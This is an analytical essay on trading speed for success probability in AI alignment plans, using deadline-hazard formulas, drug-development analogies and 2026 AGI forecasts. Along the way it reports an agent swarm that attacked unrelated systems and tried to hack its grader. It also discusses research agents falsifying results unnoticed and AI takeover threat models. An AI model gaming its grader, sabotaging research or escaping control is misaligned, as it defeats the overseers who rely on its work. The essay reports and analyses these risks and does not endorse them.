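# Making an alignment plan faster versus making it more likely to work

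## What is being weighed, and why time counts

AI alignment is research aimed at making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. An alignment plan is a program of research and engineering with that aim. For example, a team might plan to develop a test for hidden goals in a language model, find a training method that removes those goals, confirm that it works on larger models, and give it to the engineers who train the next generation.

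Such plans matter because AI systems sometimes do things that nobody asked them to do. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. The swarm also tried to hack the "grader" that scored its performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause a catastrophe.

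An alignment plan can fail because its result does not work or because it comes too late. For example, a new training method might only teach the model to hide its goal from the test, and the developers would then deploy a faulty system that they believe they have fixed. Alternatively, the method may be sound, but the team finishes it in the fourth year, after some developer has used the third year to build a system too powerful for anyone to correct.

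Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that safety progress takes time, and that developers fail if they do not have enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. He adds that this holds even if AI systems do most or all of the alignment research, because it still matters how much time those systems have. The argument assumes that AI development could realistically end in disaster. Some people reject that assumption, and they have little reason to fear either a late result or a faulty one.

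An alignment plan protects people only if it produces a method that works before the disaster happens. Its chance of success is therefore the chance that it finishes in time multiplied by the chance that the method works. Improving either chance usually takes the same staff, money and months.

### Saving time and raising the odds

One way to finish sooner is to give safety experiments more compute, the field's word for processing power. Many alignment studies involve training or running large models repeatedly, so waiting for processors delays results. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If that week was roughly typical, Anthropic could double its safety compute by moving another 6% of the total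 to safety work. That would not double the speed of the work, since extra processors do little for a team that is short of ideas.

AI research agents can take over some of the labour. They write the code for an experiment, run it and report the result, and many copies can work around the clock. Carlsmith puts great weight on automated alignment research partly because human alignment researchers are "too scarce and slow". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code is an input to research, though, so this increase doesn't imply an eightfold increase in findings.

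An easier way to save time is to remove an approval step. A team might need a committee's permission before each experiment on an unreleased model. If the committee meets once a month and each experiment builds on the one before, the team can lose up to a year to waiting in the course of a dozen experiments.

Other interventions, such as an independent audit, aim to make the result more likely to work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Six months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models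 had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Both reviews covered risk reports rather than alignment plans, but they raised problems that a research team could also have: an argument too weak for its conclusion, and a warning threshold that may have been crossed without notice. An audit makes a plan more likely to work only if the team then fixes the problems the auditors find.

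A second method is to add a backup to the plan. A developer might train a model to behave as intended and also run a separate monitoring program that reads the model's reasoning and blocks suspicious actions. If the training fails, the monitor may still catch the bad behaviour, unless whatever made the training fail also makes the monitor fail.

A longer test period is more likely to reveal rare faults. A model that misbehaves once in ten thousand tasks will probably complete a trial of a thousand tasks without misbehaving, but it will almost certainly misbehave at least once in a trial of fifty thousand.

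Most interventions affect both speed and quality. An audit takes weeks, and the team may have to pause its work in the meantime. Dropping a review committee saves time, but if its members were catching badly designed experiments, the plan becomes more likely to go wrong. Research agents can produce flawed work faster than people can check it.

Sometimes a change makes a plan both faster and more likely to work. Rojas reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to projects in areas such as alignment. With more people, the alignment teams may finish existing studies sooner and run checks that nobody had time for before.

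In the same announcement, Anthropic traded time for better odds by postponing the pretraining of its next model at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data.) The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Judging the trade would require knowing how much the odds improved and how much six weeks were worth.

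### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. How large their share is depends on what one counts. Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). By the company's other measure, AI-driven work used about 12% of its research compute in one week of July.

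*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

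Agents that speed up work on capabilities can speed up work on safety too. If they sped up both by the same factor, an alignment plan would be finished sooner, but it would also be needed sooner, so it would be no more likely to be ready in time. Its chances improve only if safety research speeds up more than everything else.

Developers are publicly debating how fast to go. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower growth in capabilities so that risk prevention "has time to keep up", and argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He did not hold this view in 2023. Models were then too weak to show much of the behaviour that now worries researchers, so there was little useful work to do with extra time. Under any plan, the value of extra time depends on what a team can do with it.

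Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the proposal. Karpf's own complaint is about who decides. Anthropic is currently winning the race, and Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

People disagree about whether moderate care is enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable" and maintains that the right choices can make the risks very small. Those choices include how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this to mean that good operational practice plus some caution will do, and considers the standard of safety that Anthropic has set "woefully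 inadequate". Much of this dispute is about how far extra time would improve the odds of success. If a few months of careful work would improve them greatly, a modest delay is well worth it. If the odds would still be poor after those months, the delay achieves little, and developers need either much more time or a different plan.

### Four quantities and an example plan

To compare a gain in speed with a gain in quality, one needs four quantities.

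The completion time is how long the plan takes until its result can be used. It includes the time engineers need to build the method into the training of a real system after researchers write up their findings.

The success probability is the chance that the plan's result works, given that the plan finishes in time. This definition separates the risk of finishing late from the risk that the result doesn't work. A slow, thorough plan can have a high success probability and still be likely to fail, because it will probably be late.

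The deadline is the uncertain date after which the plan's result comes too late to matter. It might be the day some developer first runs a system that people can no longer correct or switch off, and people might recognise that day only in hindsight. Forecasts of AI progress help narrow the range of likely dates, but they do not identify a single date.

The deadline hazard expresses this uncertainty as the rate at which the deadline arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. For comparison, suppose that each drinking glass in a café has a hazard of breaking of 0.20 a year, and that the café starts the year with sixty glasses and buys no new ones. About one breaks in the first month, because a twelfth of 0.20 is one in sixty. The risk to each remaining glass stays the same, but fewer break each month because fewer are left, so slightly less than a fifth of the original sixty break within the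 year.

If a hazard is constant, age makes no difference, so a glass that has lasted three years is as likely to break next month as a new one. Many real hazards change over time. A person's hazard of dying is much higher at ninety than at thirty, and the deadline hazard may well rise as AI systems become more capable. But a constant rate is the simplest place to start.

Suppose a plan has a completion time of 3 years, a success probability of 40% and a constant deadline hazard of 0.20 a year. These numbers are only illustrative. The team does not know whether it has three years, since the deadline could come next month or in fifteen years. Even if the team finishes in time, the plan is more likely to fail than to work.

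The team's manager has the budget for one change. More processors would let the team finish sooner, while an independent audit would delay the finish but make the result more likely to work. The low success probability is a reason to choose the audit, and the three years of exposure to the deadline are a reason to choose the processors. To decide, the manager needs to know how large a rise in success probability would make up for a given delay.

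## Work out how much success probability a year is worth

The chance that an alignment plan finishes in time and works, or the chance of winning for short, is

chance of winning = p × S(T)

where p is the success probability, T is the completion time, and S(T) is the chance that the deadline has not arrived by time T. The manager's processors would raise S(T), while the audit would raise p but lower S(T).

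### The formula with a constant hazard

To find S(T), split the plan's three years into months. With a hazard of 0.20 a year, the deadline has about one chance in sixty of arriving in any given month. The plan therefore gets through one month with probability 59/60, and through 36 months with probability (59/60)^36, or about 55%. Splitting the time into days or hours changes the answer slightly, and it settles at

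S(T) = exp(−hT)

where h is the hazard and exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Here hT is 0.6, and S(T) is 0.549.

Economists use the same formula for other disasters that could happen at any time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies it to the loss of human control over AI. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%, chance of catastrophe within the year. The chance is slightly below 12% because each month's hazard applies only if the catastrophe hasn't already happened.

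The example plan has a 40% chance of working, so its chance of winning is 0.40 × 0.549, or 22.0%. Saving a year would raise the chance of winning to 26.8%. Increasing the success probability to 50% without any delay would raise it to 27.4%, so ten percentage points of success probability are worth slightly more than a year.

Now suppose that a change raises the success probability from p to p′ but delays the plan by Δt years. It pays only if p′ × exp(−h(T + Δt)) is larger than p × exp(−hT), which simplifies to

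p′/p > exp(hΔt)

To break even on a one-year delay, the success probability has to rise by a factor of exp(0.20), or 1.221. That takes it from 40% to 48.9%, a gain of 8.9 points. For a three-month audit, the break-even gain is 2.1 points.

A gain of 2.1 points makes the audit better than doing nothing, but the manager could also buy the processors. If the processors would save six months, choosing the audit instead means finishing nine months later, so the audit has to add about 6.5 points to be the better choice.

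The test doesn't depend on the completion time T, because with a constant hazard, a year's delay removes the same fraction of the chance of winning whether the plan takes three years or ten. The starting success probability p still matters a great deal. At p = 5%, the break-even gain for a year is only 1.1 points, because a team whose method will probably fail loses little by finishing late. At p = 90%, delaying a plan by more than about six months to improve it is never worthwhile, since even certain success would not make up for the longer wait.

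When the hazard is higher, a delay must raise the success probability by much more to be worthwhile. At h = 0.6 and p = 40%, a year's delay requires a gain of 33 points, to about 73%, which few audits could achieve. At that hazard, delaying more than about eighteen months would be a mistake even if the resulting plan were certain to work. The hazard estimate can therefore be enough to determine whether the faster plan is better.

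McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, considers a similar trade for humanity as a whole. Delaying superintelligent AI (AI much more capable than the best human minds) by a year would give alignment researchers more time, which McAleese guesses would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by about one percentage point from a starting level of 50%. But the delay would also leave humanity exposed for longer to other threats that a well-aligned superintelligence could remove. Natural threats such as asteroids pose little risk, about one in 10,000 per century, but new technologies such as synthetic biology could be far more dangerous.

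McAleese concludes that the delay is worthwhile if these other threats add less than about one point of risk a year. Under the formula, the limit is about two points. If p is 50%, half of the futures that another disaster would cut short would have ended in an AI catastrophe anyway, so a hazard of 2% a year lowers the chance of success by only one point. The guess that a year of research adds one point is a larger source of uncertainty.

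### If being late is not always fatal

The formula so far treats every late plan as a loss. But the world might come through anyway, for instance because powerful AI systems turn out to be easier to correct than researchers feared. The fallback probability, b, is the chance of a good outcome if the plan is not ready in time. Including it gives

chance of a good outcome = S(T) × p + (1 − S(T)) × b = b + S(T) × (p − b)

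The right-hand side shows what finishing in time is worth. The world has a chance b without the plan, and a plan that is ready in time adds the difference between p and b. A delay therefore pays only if

(p′ − b)/(p − b) > exp(hΔt)

With b = 20%, the example plan adds 20 points if it finishes in time. To justify a year's delay, those 20 points must grow by 22.1%, to 24.4. The break-even gain is 4.4 points, half what it was without a fallback.

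With b no longer zero, the manager's chance of a good outcome starts at 31.0%. Saving a year raises it to 33.4%. Raising p by ten points to 50% instead brings it to 36.5%. The increase in p now adds more than twice as much as the saved year, although the two gains were nearly equal when b was zero.

If b equals p, saving time is worth nothing. If b is higher than p, the team should not use the plan's result, because the world would do better without it.

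The fallback makes a year worth less success probability only if a faulty result uses up the fallback. That assumption is reasonable if developers deploy a dangerous system because they wrongly believe they have fixed it. But if the team notices that its method has failed, the world may still have the same 20% chance it would have had without the plan. In that case, the chance of a good outcome is b + S(T) × p × (1 − b), the test goes back to p′/p > exp(hΔt), and a year is again worth 8.9 points. A fallback therefore justifies taking longer only to the extent that a faulty result leaves the world with a lower chance than it would have had without the plan.

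Estimates of b vary enormously. *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom describing Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's view that "if anyone builds AGI, everyone dies". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks.) Anyone who holds that view should put b near zero.

Gan takes a less pessimistic figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if the leading developer goes at full speed from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That suggests a b of about 25%, but this isn't quite the chance of success without any plan, because Gan's model has the developer use 5% of its computing power for safety even at full speed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) also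 uses 75%, but cites Greenblatt's estimate for a takeoff with almost no safety effort, which is closer to what b means.

Older estimates are often more optimistic. McAleese cites two surveys in which experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 18% and 5%, and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for this century. Subtracting these numbers from 100% would overstate b, because at least Ord's estimate already assumes that humanity makes a serious effort to reduce the risk. McAleese's own figure for a superintelligence built in 2022, when researchers had done little alignment work, was 50%.

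People who disagree about b will disagree about speed even if they agree about everything else, including audits and AI timelines. Suppose an audit would delay the example plan by a year and raise its success probability by five points. Someone who puts b at zero should reject the audit, because a year is then worth 8.9 points, but someone who puts b at 25% should accept it, because a year is then worth only 3.3.

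The pessimist's hurry applies only to the alignment plan, so it is compatible with wanting AI development to slow down, as pessimists often do. Slower development moves the deadline back and gives the plan more time. Pessimists may also think that p is very low, in which case delaying the plan by a year makes little difference. At p = 5% and b = 0, it lowers the probability of success by 1.1 points. The size of the loss depends on the gap between p and b, so two people with very different views of the danger can arrive at the same figure.

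### When the hazard changes over time

If the hazard is not constant, the test for a delay uses the hazard that accumulates between the old finishing date and the new one instead of hΔt. For example, the hazard in year 1 doesn't affect whether a team should delay a plan from year 3 to year 4, because the team faces it either way.

In the extreme case, everybody knows the date of the deadline, and saving time helps only if it lets a plan meet the deadline. If the deadline is the end of year 4, a plan that takes three years is sure to be in time. Finishing in two years would add nothing, so the team should spend the spare year on improvements. For a plan that would take four and a half years, saving six months raises the chance of winning from zero to 40%.

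Gan works with a fixed limit of this kind. In the scenario, a developer could reach the final level of capability in 18 months and can delay for another 12 before a rival catches up, so it has 30 months in all. If all its computing power goes to safety research, the developer needs at least 17.2 months to learn enough to keep the monthly risk under a chosen ceiling, which is within the limit. If safety research were half as productive, this would take more than 34 months, and no allocation of computing power could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

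Most real uncertainty lies somewhere between a constant hazard and a known date. Suppose that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between the start of year 2 and the end of year 6, with time measured so that the range runs from 2.0 to 6.0 years from now. A plan that finishes within that range has a chance (6 − T)/4 of being in time. With p = 40% and b = 0, the results are:

| Completion time | Chance of being in time | Chance of winning | Rise in p that equals saving a year |
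|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 75% | 30% | 13.3 points |
| 4 years | 50% | 20% | 20 points |
| 5 years | 25% | 10% | 40 points |

Saving a year always adds ten percentage points to the chance of success here, but a late plan has a smaller chance to begin with. Ten points raise a 30% chance by a third and double a 10% chance, so a quality improvement has to be much larger to match a year saved on a late plan. The hazard, meaning the rate at which the deadline arrives given that it hasn't yet, rises from 0.25 a year at year 2 to 0.5 at year 4 and 1 at year 5.

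If the deadline has a latest possible date, people whose plan is running late should therefore favour speed. Running late doesn't change the trade-off between speed and the probability of success if the hazard is constant.

### When the completion time is uncertain

Research teams seldom know how long their work will take, and putting the average completion time into the formula generally gives the wrong answer.

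A plan that takes either one year or five, with even odds, takes three years on average. At a constant hazard of 0.20, it has a 0.819 chance of being in time if it takes one year and 0.368 if it takes five, which averages 0.593. A plan that certainly takes three years has a 0.549 chance. With p = 40%, the uncertain plan succeeds 23.7% of the time and the three-year plan 22.0%. The uncertain plan does as well as one that certainly takes 2.6 years, so the spread in its duration is worth almost five months.

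The spread helps because finishing two years early gains more than finishing two years late loses. The deadline removes about a fifth of the remaining chance each year, so it removes less in the years after year three than in the years before. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of an upward-bending curve's values at two points is higher than its value at the midpoint.

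Schwartz (2003), in *Patents and R&D as Real Options*, found a large effect of this kind in an imaginary drug project. The project could spend at most $10 million a year, so uncertainty about its total cost also made its duration uncertain. When Schwartz treated cost and future income as certain, the project was worth minus $7.4 million, so a firm would turn it down. When both could vary, its average value rose to about plus $5.2 million, even though the firm could not abandon it if things went badly. Schwartz attributes the difference to Jensen's inequality.

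A known deadline can reverse the result. If the deadline is year 4, the plan that certainly takes three years always finishes in time and succeeds 40% of the time, while the uncertain plan finishes in time only half as often and succeeds 20% of the time. If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere from 2 to 6 years from now, the certain plan is still better, with a 75% chance of finishing in time against 62.5%. Finishing in one year rather than two doesn't help the uncertain plan, because the deadline can't arrive before year 2. A plan equally likely to take two years or four would do exactly as well as the certain plan.

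People tend to dislike this sort of gamble. *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (2020) studies choices in which the prize is fixed but its date is random. Under the standard theory of discounting, people should prefer the random date to a certain one with the same average, but in an experiment with real payments, almost all subjects made choices that violated this rule. The subjects were choosing for themselves and may have valued predictability. That reason doesn't apply to a manager who wants the highest chance of winning, who should not make sacrifices for a predictable schedule unless the deadline is predictable too.

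*Net present value approaches for drug discovery* (Svennebring and Wikberg, 2013) accounts for research that may never finish by treating the search for a new drug as a series of yearly chances. In one example, a team that spends $3 million a year has a 21% chance of finding its first candidate in the first year, 17% in the second, and so on down to 8% in the fifth. That leaves about a 31% chance of finding nothing in five years. The paper calculates the project's value for each possible date of discovery, then averages those values, weighting each by the probability of its date.

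An alignment team can do the same with S(T). It lists the possible completion times, finds the chance of being in time for each, and averages those chances, counting a plan that never finishes as zero. An average completion time would leave out the possibility that the plan never finishes.

### When hard problems also take longer

The calculations above assume that the plan is equally likely to work however long it takes. Often this is false, because a hard problem both slows a team down and makes it more likely to fail. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Abrantes-Metz, Adams and Metz found this pattern in late-stage drug development, where drugs that took longer were less likely to succeed. The delay need not have caused the failures, since a drug with ambiguous trial results may need more trials and is also less likely to succeed.

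Suppose the team is equally likely to face an easy problem or a hard one. The easy problem takes one year and gives a 60% chance of success, while the hard one takes five years and gives 20%. The averages are still three years and 40%, but at a constant hazard of 0.20 the chance of winning is now 28.2%, up from 23.7% when the plan had a 40% chance of success on either problem. It is higher because the deadline now mainly cuts off attempts that would probably have failed anyway. Even with a known deadline at year 4, the chance of winning rises from 20% to 30%.

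The success probability p covers only plans that finish in time, and those are disproportionately the easy ones. In the example, p is 47.6%, while the average over all attempts is 40%. A team that estimated p from every past project, including the late ones, and then multiplied it by S(T) would count the hard problems against itself twice.

It also affects which improvements are worth making. Saving a year on the hard problem alone adds 0.8 points to the chance of winning, half of what it would add if the success probability were 40% in both cases. Raising the success probability by ten points adds 4.1 points if the improvement works on the easy problem and 1.8 if it works on the hard one. The team therefore gains most from improving its work in the cases where it will probably finish in time. A change that saves six months in both cases still raises the chance of winning by 10.5% in relative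 terms.

If a year passes without a result, the team learns that its problem is hard, and the success probability drops to 20%. With no fallback, another year's delay then breaks even if it raises that probability by 4.4 percentage points. At a constant hazard, a team that has fallen behind because its problem is hard should therefore accept a delay for a smaller improvement. If the deadline has a latest possible date, the hazard rises over time, which increases the improvement needed to justify a delay.

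### The same trade in drug development

The factor exp(−hT) works like a discount factor in finance. At an interest rate r, a payment due in T years is worth exp(−rT) times the same payment today. The formula for the chance of winning discounts success in the same way, with the deadline hazard h in place of r.

Schwartz gives the drug project a constant yearly chance of sudden failure, for example because another firm wins the race for the patent, and adds that chance to the discount rate. If such events end half of all projects during ten years of development, then exp(−10λ) = 0.5, and the yearly hazard λ is about 0.07. With a risk-free interest rate of 5%, the firm discounts at about 12% a year before adjusting for market risk. A rival's patent affects the drug firm in roughly the same way that the deadline affects an alignment team.

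*CBO's Model of Drug Development* (Adams, 2025) describes how the US Congressional Budget Office models a firm's decision to start the final phase of clinical trials. The firm multiplies its discounted revenue by the probability of success and subtracts the cost. The Office discounts at 8.6% a year. At that rate, a year's delay would have to raise a project's 40% chance of success by about 3.4 percentage points to be justified, compared with 8.9 points for the alignment plan.

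*The value of improving the productivity of the drug development process* (2002) uses the costs of 68 drugs at 10 companies to simulate the savings from faster development and higher success rates. Halving the length of every phase lowers the cost per approved drug by $235 million. Raising the success rate from 21.5% to one in three lowers it by $221 million to $242 million. So for these companies, halving development time was worth about as much as raising the probability of success by 12 percentage points.

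The balance differs for particular changes to a trial. Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, asked experts how various strategies would affect cost, time and the chance of passing each phase. One was adaptive design, which lets researchers alter a trial as results come in. It cut the time by only 1.6% but raised the chance of passing by 19.2%, and the expected cost of a new drug fell from $879 million to $679 million. These are expert judgments rather than measured effects, but they show that a strategy can barely speed up a project and still be among the best available.

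A late drug usually still earns money, though for fewer years before its patent expires, whereas a late alignment plan is worth nothing and leaves the world with only its fallback probability. Drug companies also count the cost of each improvement. The formula for the chance of winning leaves cost out, so it can compare only changes that cost the same. If the audit cost half as much as the processors, the manager should compare buying all the processors with buying the audit and half the processors.

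## Estimate the deadline

To replace the example's hazard of 0.20 a year with an estimate, a team has to decide which event would make its result useless, find a forecast of that event, and convert the forecast into a yearly rate.

### Which event counts

People who talk about AI "timelines" often mean different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six, including the day AI takes over AI research, the day an AI takeover is visible to everyone, and a "Point of No Return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These dates could be years apart. A team needs to estimate the date after which its own result would no longer help.

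For some plans, that event is the automation of AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, describe a "Superhuman AI Researcher". Roughly, a company has one when it would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. AI systems could then design their own successors, and the forecasters warn that using a misaligned AI researcher for this would be extremely dangerous. A team that wants to align the AI researcher itself must therefore finish before the company uses it to design its successor.

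AI that could sabotage alignment work may arrive earlier. A team that relies on AI agents to run its experiments needs a reliable way to check them before they can falsify results without the team noticing. After that point, the team can't trust its own findings. A team that runs its experiments by hand does not face this deadline.

A method for controlling superintelligence has to be ready before anyone builds an AI that could take over. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks such an AI could come soon. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says developers may well lose control partway through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. If so, the deadline comes before the most capable system exists.

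An irreversible deployment can be a deadline even if AI gains no new abilities. If a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, nobody can be sure of applying a later fix to every copy. Christiano worries that if a laboratory built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, someone would steal it in the meantime.

A plan may face several of these deadlines. Suppose the example plan comes too late if someone builds an AI that could take over, with a hazard of 0.12 a year, or if a thief steals the model the plan was meant to fix, with a hazard of 0.08 a year. If the two events are independent, their hazards add up to the 0.20 a year used in the example.

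Adding hazards is a mistake when one event leads to the other. Automated AI research would probably make AI that could take over arrive much sooner, so a team that added those two hazards would count much of the same risk twice. If the first event makes the result useless, the team can ignore the second.

Parts of a plan can also have different deadlines. Suppose a team needs one year to develop a check on its research agents, which must be ready before the agents become able to deceive the team. That event has a hazard of 0.40 per year. The full method takes three years and must be ready before AI could take over, which has a hazard of 0.20 per year. The team has a 67% chance of meeting the first deadline and a 55% chance of meeting the second. If the two deadlines were independent, it would have a 37% chance of meeting both. The true chance is probably higher, because slow AI progress would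 postpone both events, but it can't exceed 55%.

### Turn a forecast into a hazard

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability P of happening within t years. With a constant hazard h, the chance that it hasn't happened by then is exp(−ht), which must equal 1 − P. Therefore

h = −ln(1 − P)/t

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 50% chance within 3 years gives 0.693/3, or about 0.23 a year, slightly more than in the example.

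Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "minimal AGI" a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He made the forecast roughly two years ahead of that date, so the hazard is 0.693/2, or about 0.35 a year.

The wording of a forecast can matter as much as its percentage. If "by 2028" means by the end of that year, the forecast covers three years instead of two, and the same 50% gives a lower hazard of 0.23.

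If Minimal AGI were the example plan's deadline, the plan would have a 35% chance of finishing in time and a 14% chance of winning. A year's delay would have to raise the success probability by about 17 percentage points to be justified.

But the deadline may be later than Minimal AGI, which Legg defines as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The Decoder reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after that. Full AGI could also match exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories. An alignment method could still be useful during those years, and Minimal AGI might do some of the research needed to develop it.

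If full AGI is the deadline and the gap is at least three years, the three-year plan is sure to finish in time, and its chance of success is 40% rather than 14%. But the gap may be shorter, because Mowshowitz expects a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to superintelligence, and a very capable Minimal AGI might almost be such a researcher.

A forecast with two dates can show whether the hazard changes. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, gives a 60% chance that it arrives by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. That makes the hazard about 0.27 a year until 2030. Half of the remaining 40% falls in the next five years, so the hazard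 drops to 0.14 a year.

A falling hazard makes sense if the forecaster doesn't know how hard the problem is, because reaching 2030 without an Automated Coder would be evidence that the fast forecasts were wrong. If the Automated Coder's arrival were the deadline and the plan had a 40% chance of success with no fallback, a one-year delay before 2030 would have to raise that chance by about 12 percentage points to break even. A one-year delay after 2030 would have to raise it by only about 6.

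Many forecasts also assume that nobody slows AI down. The August update forecasts what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible. Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on a similar assumption, which implies a hazard of 0.41. If there is a 25% chance that developers or governments slow things down enough to rule that out, the probability of superintelligence that year drops to 25% and the hazard to 0.29.

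### What forecasters expected in late 2026

In November 2026, many forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

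The group used several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing research directions, gave a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in the second half of 2027. Extrapolating how much researchers say AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The group's main model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave February 2027. These dates are fairly close together, but much of the data comes from Anthropic, so the methods could all be wrong for the same reason.

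Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people expect full superintelligence that year. Mowshowitz still thinks humanity could pass the point of no return in 2027, but considers this unlikely.

The main dispute is about what happens after AI automates AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. METR's findings convinced Davidson that the first link is much stronger than he had thought, but they changed his view of the second link less. Research has sped up about twofold without running short of compute for experiments, but a shortage could still slow it later. Davidson therefore changed his forecast for automated AI research a lot, and his forecast for an intelligence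 explosion only moderately.

Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. People with long timelines often argue that an AI could be superhuman at AI research and still lack the data it needs to master other fields. For example, it might need records from factories or hospitals, which it could not produce by running experiments on other models. METR studied only AI research, so its report is not evidence against this view.

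In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo discusses the question with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gives about 20%. Erdil doubts that better AI could keep speeding up AI research for long without more computing power and data. His median date for full automation is 2040.

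The forecasts imply these hazards, counting from the date of each forecast:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | 0.38–0.92 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence, without a slowdown | about 1 in 3 within a year | 0.41 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any expert | over 50% before 2029 | over 0.33 |
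| Erdil | AI more competent than any expert | about 20% before 2029 | 0.11 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | about 10% within a year | 0.11 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 50% by 2040 | 0.05 |

Christiano's two hazards differ because superintelligence might not lead to a takeover. A team can use either event as its deadline, but it has to choose a fallback probability to match. If the deadline is the arrival of superintelligence, the fallback probability includes the chance that the superintelligence is harmless, whereas for a takeover it should be close to zero. Combining the takeover hazard with a high fallback probability would count the harmless cases twice.

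Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree enough to change what the manager should do. If the deadline is the arrival of AI more competent than any expert, and there is no fallback, delaying the example plan by a year is worthwhile only if it raises the plan's chance of working by 4.5 percentage points on Erdil's forecast, or by at least 15.7 on Kokotajlo's. A year-long audit that added ten points would be worthwhile on Erdil's forecast but not on Kokotajlo's.

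Someone who finds both forecasts equally credible should average the chances of being in time rather than the hazards. Over three years, Erdil's hazard leaves a 73% chance that the deadline hasn't arrived, and a hazard of 0.33 for Kokotajlo leaves 37%. The average is 55%, which matches the example's hazard of 0.20. Averaging the hazards instead would give 0.22. The combined hazard also falls over time, since each year without such an AI makes Erdil's forecast more credible.

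Other well-known forecasts are harder to convert because they don't include probabilities. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). If Hassabis means a 50% chance of AGI by then, the hazard is between 0.23 and 0.35 per year.

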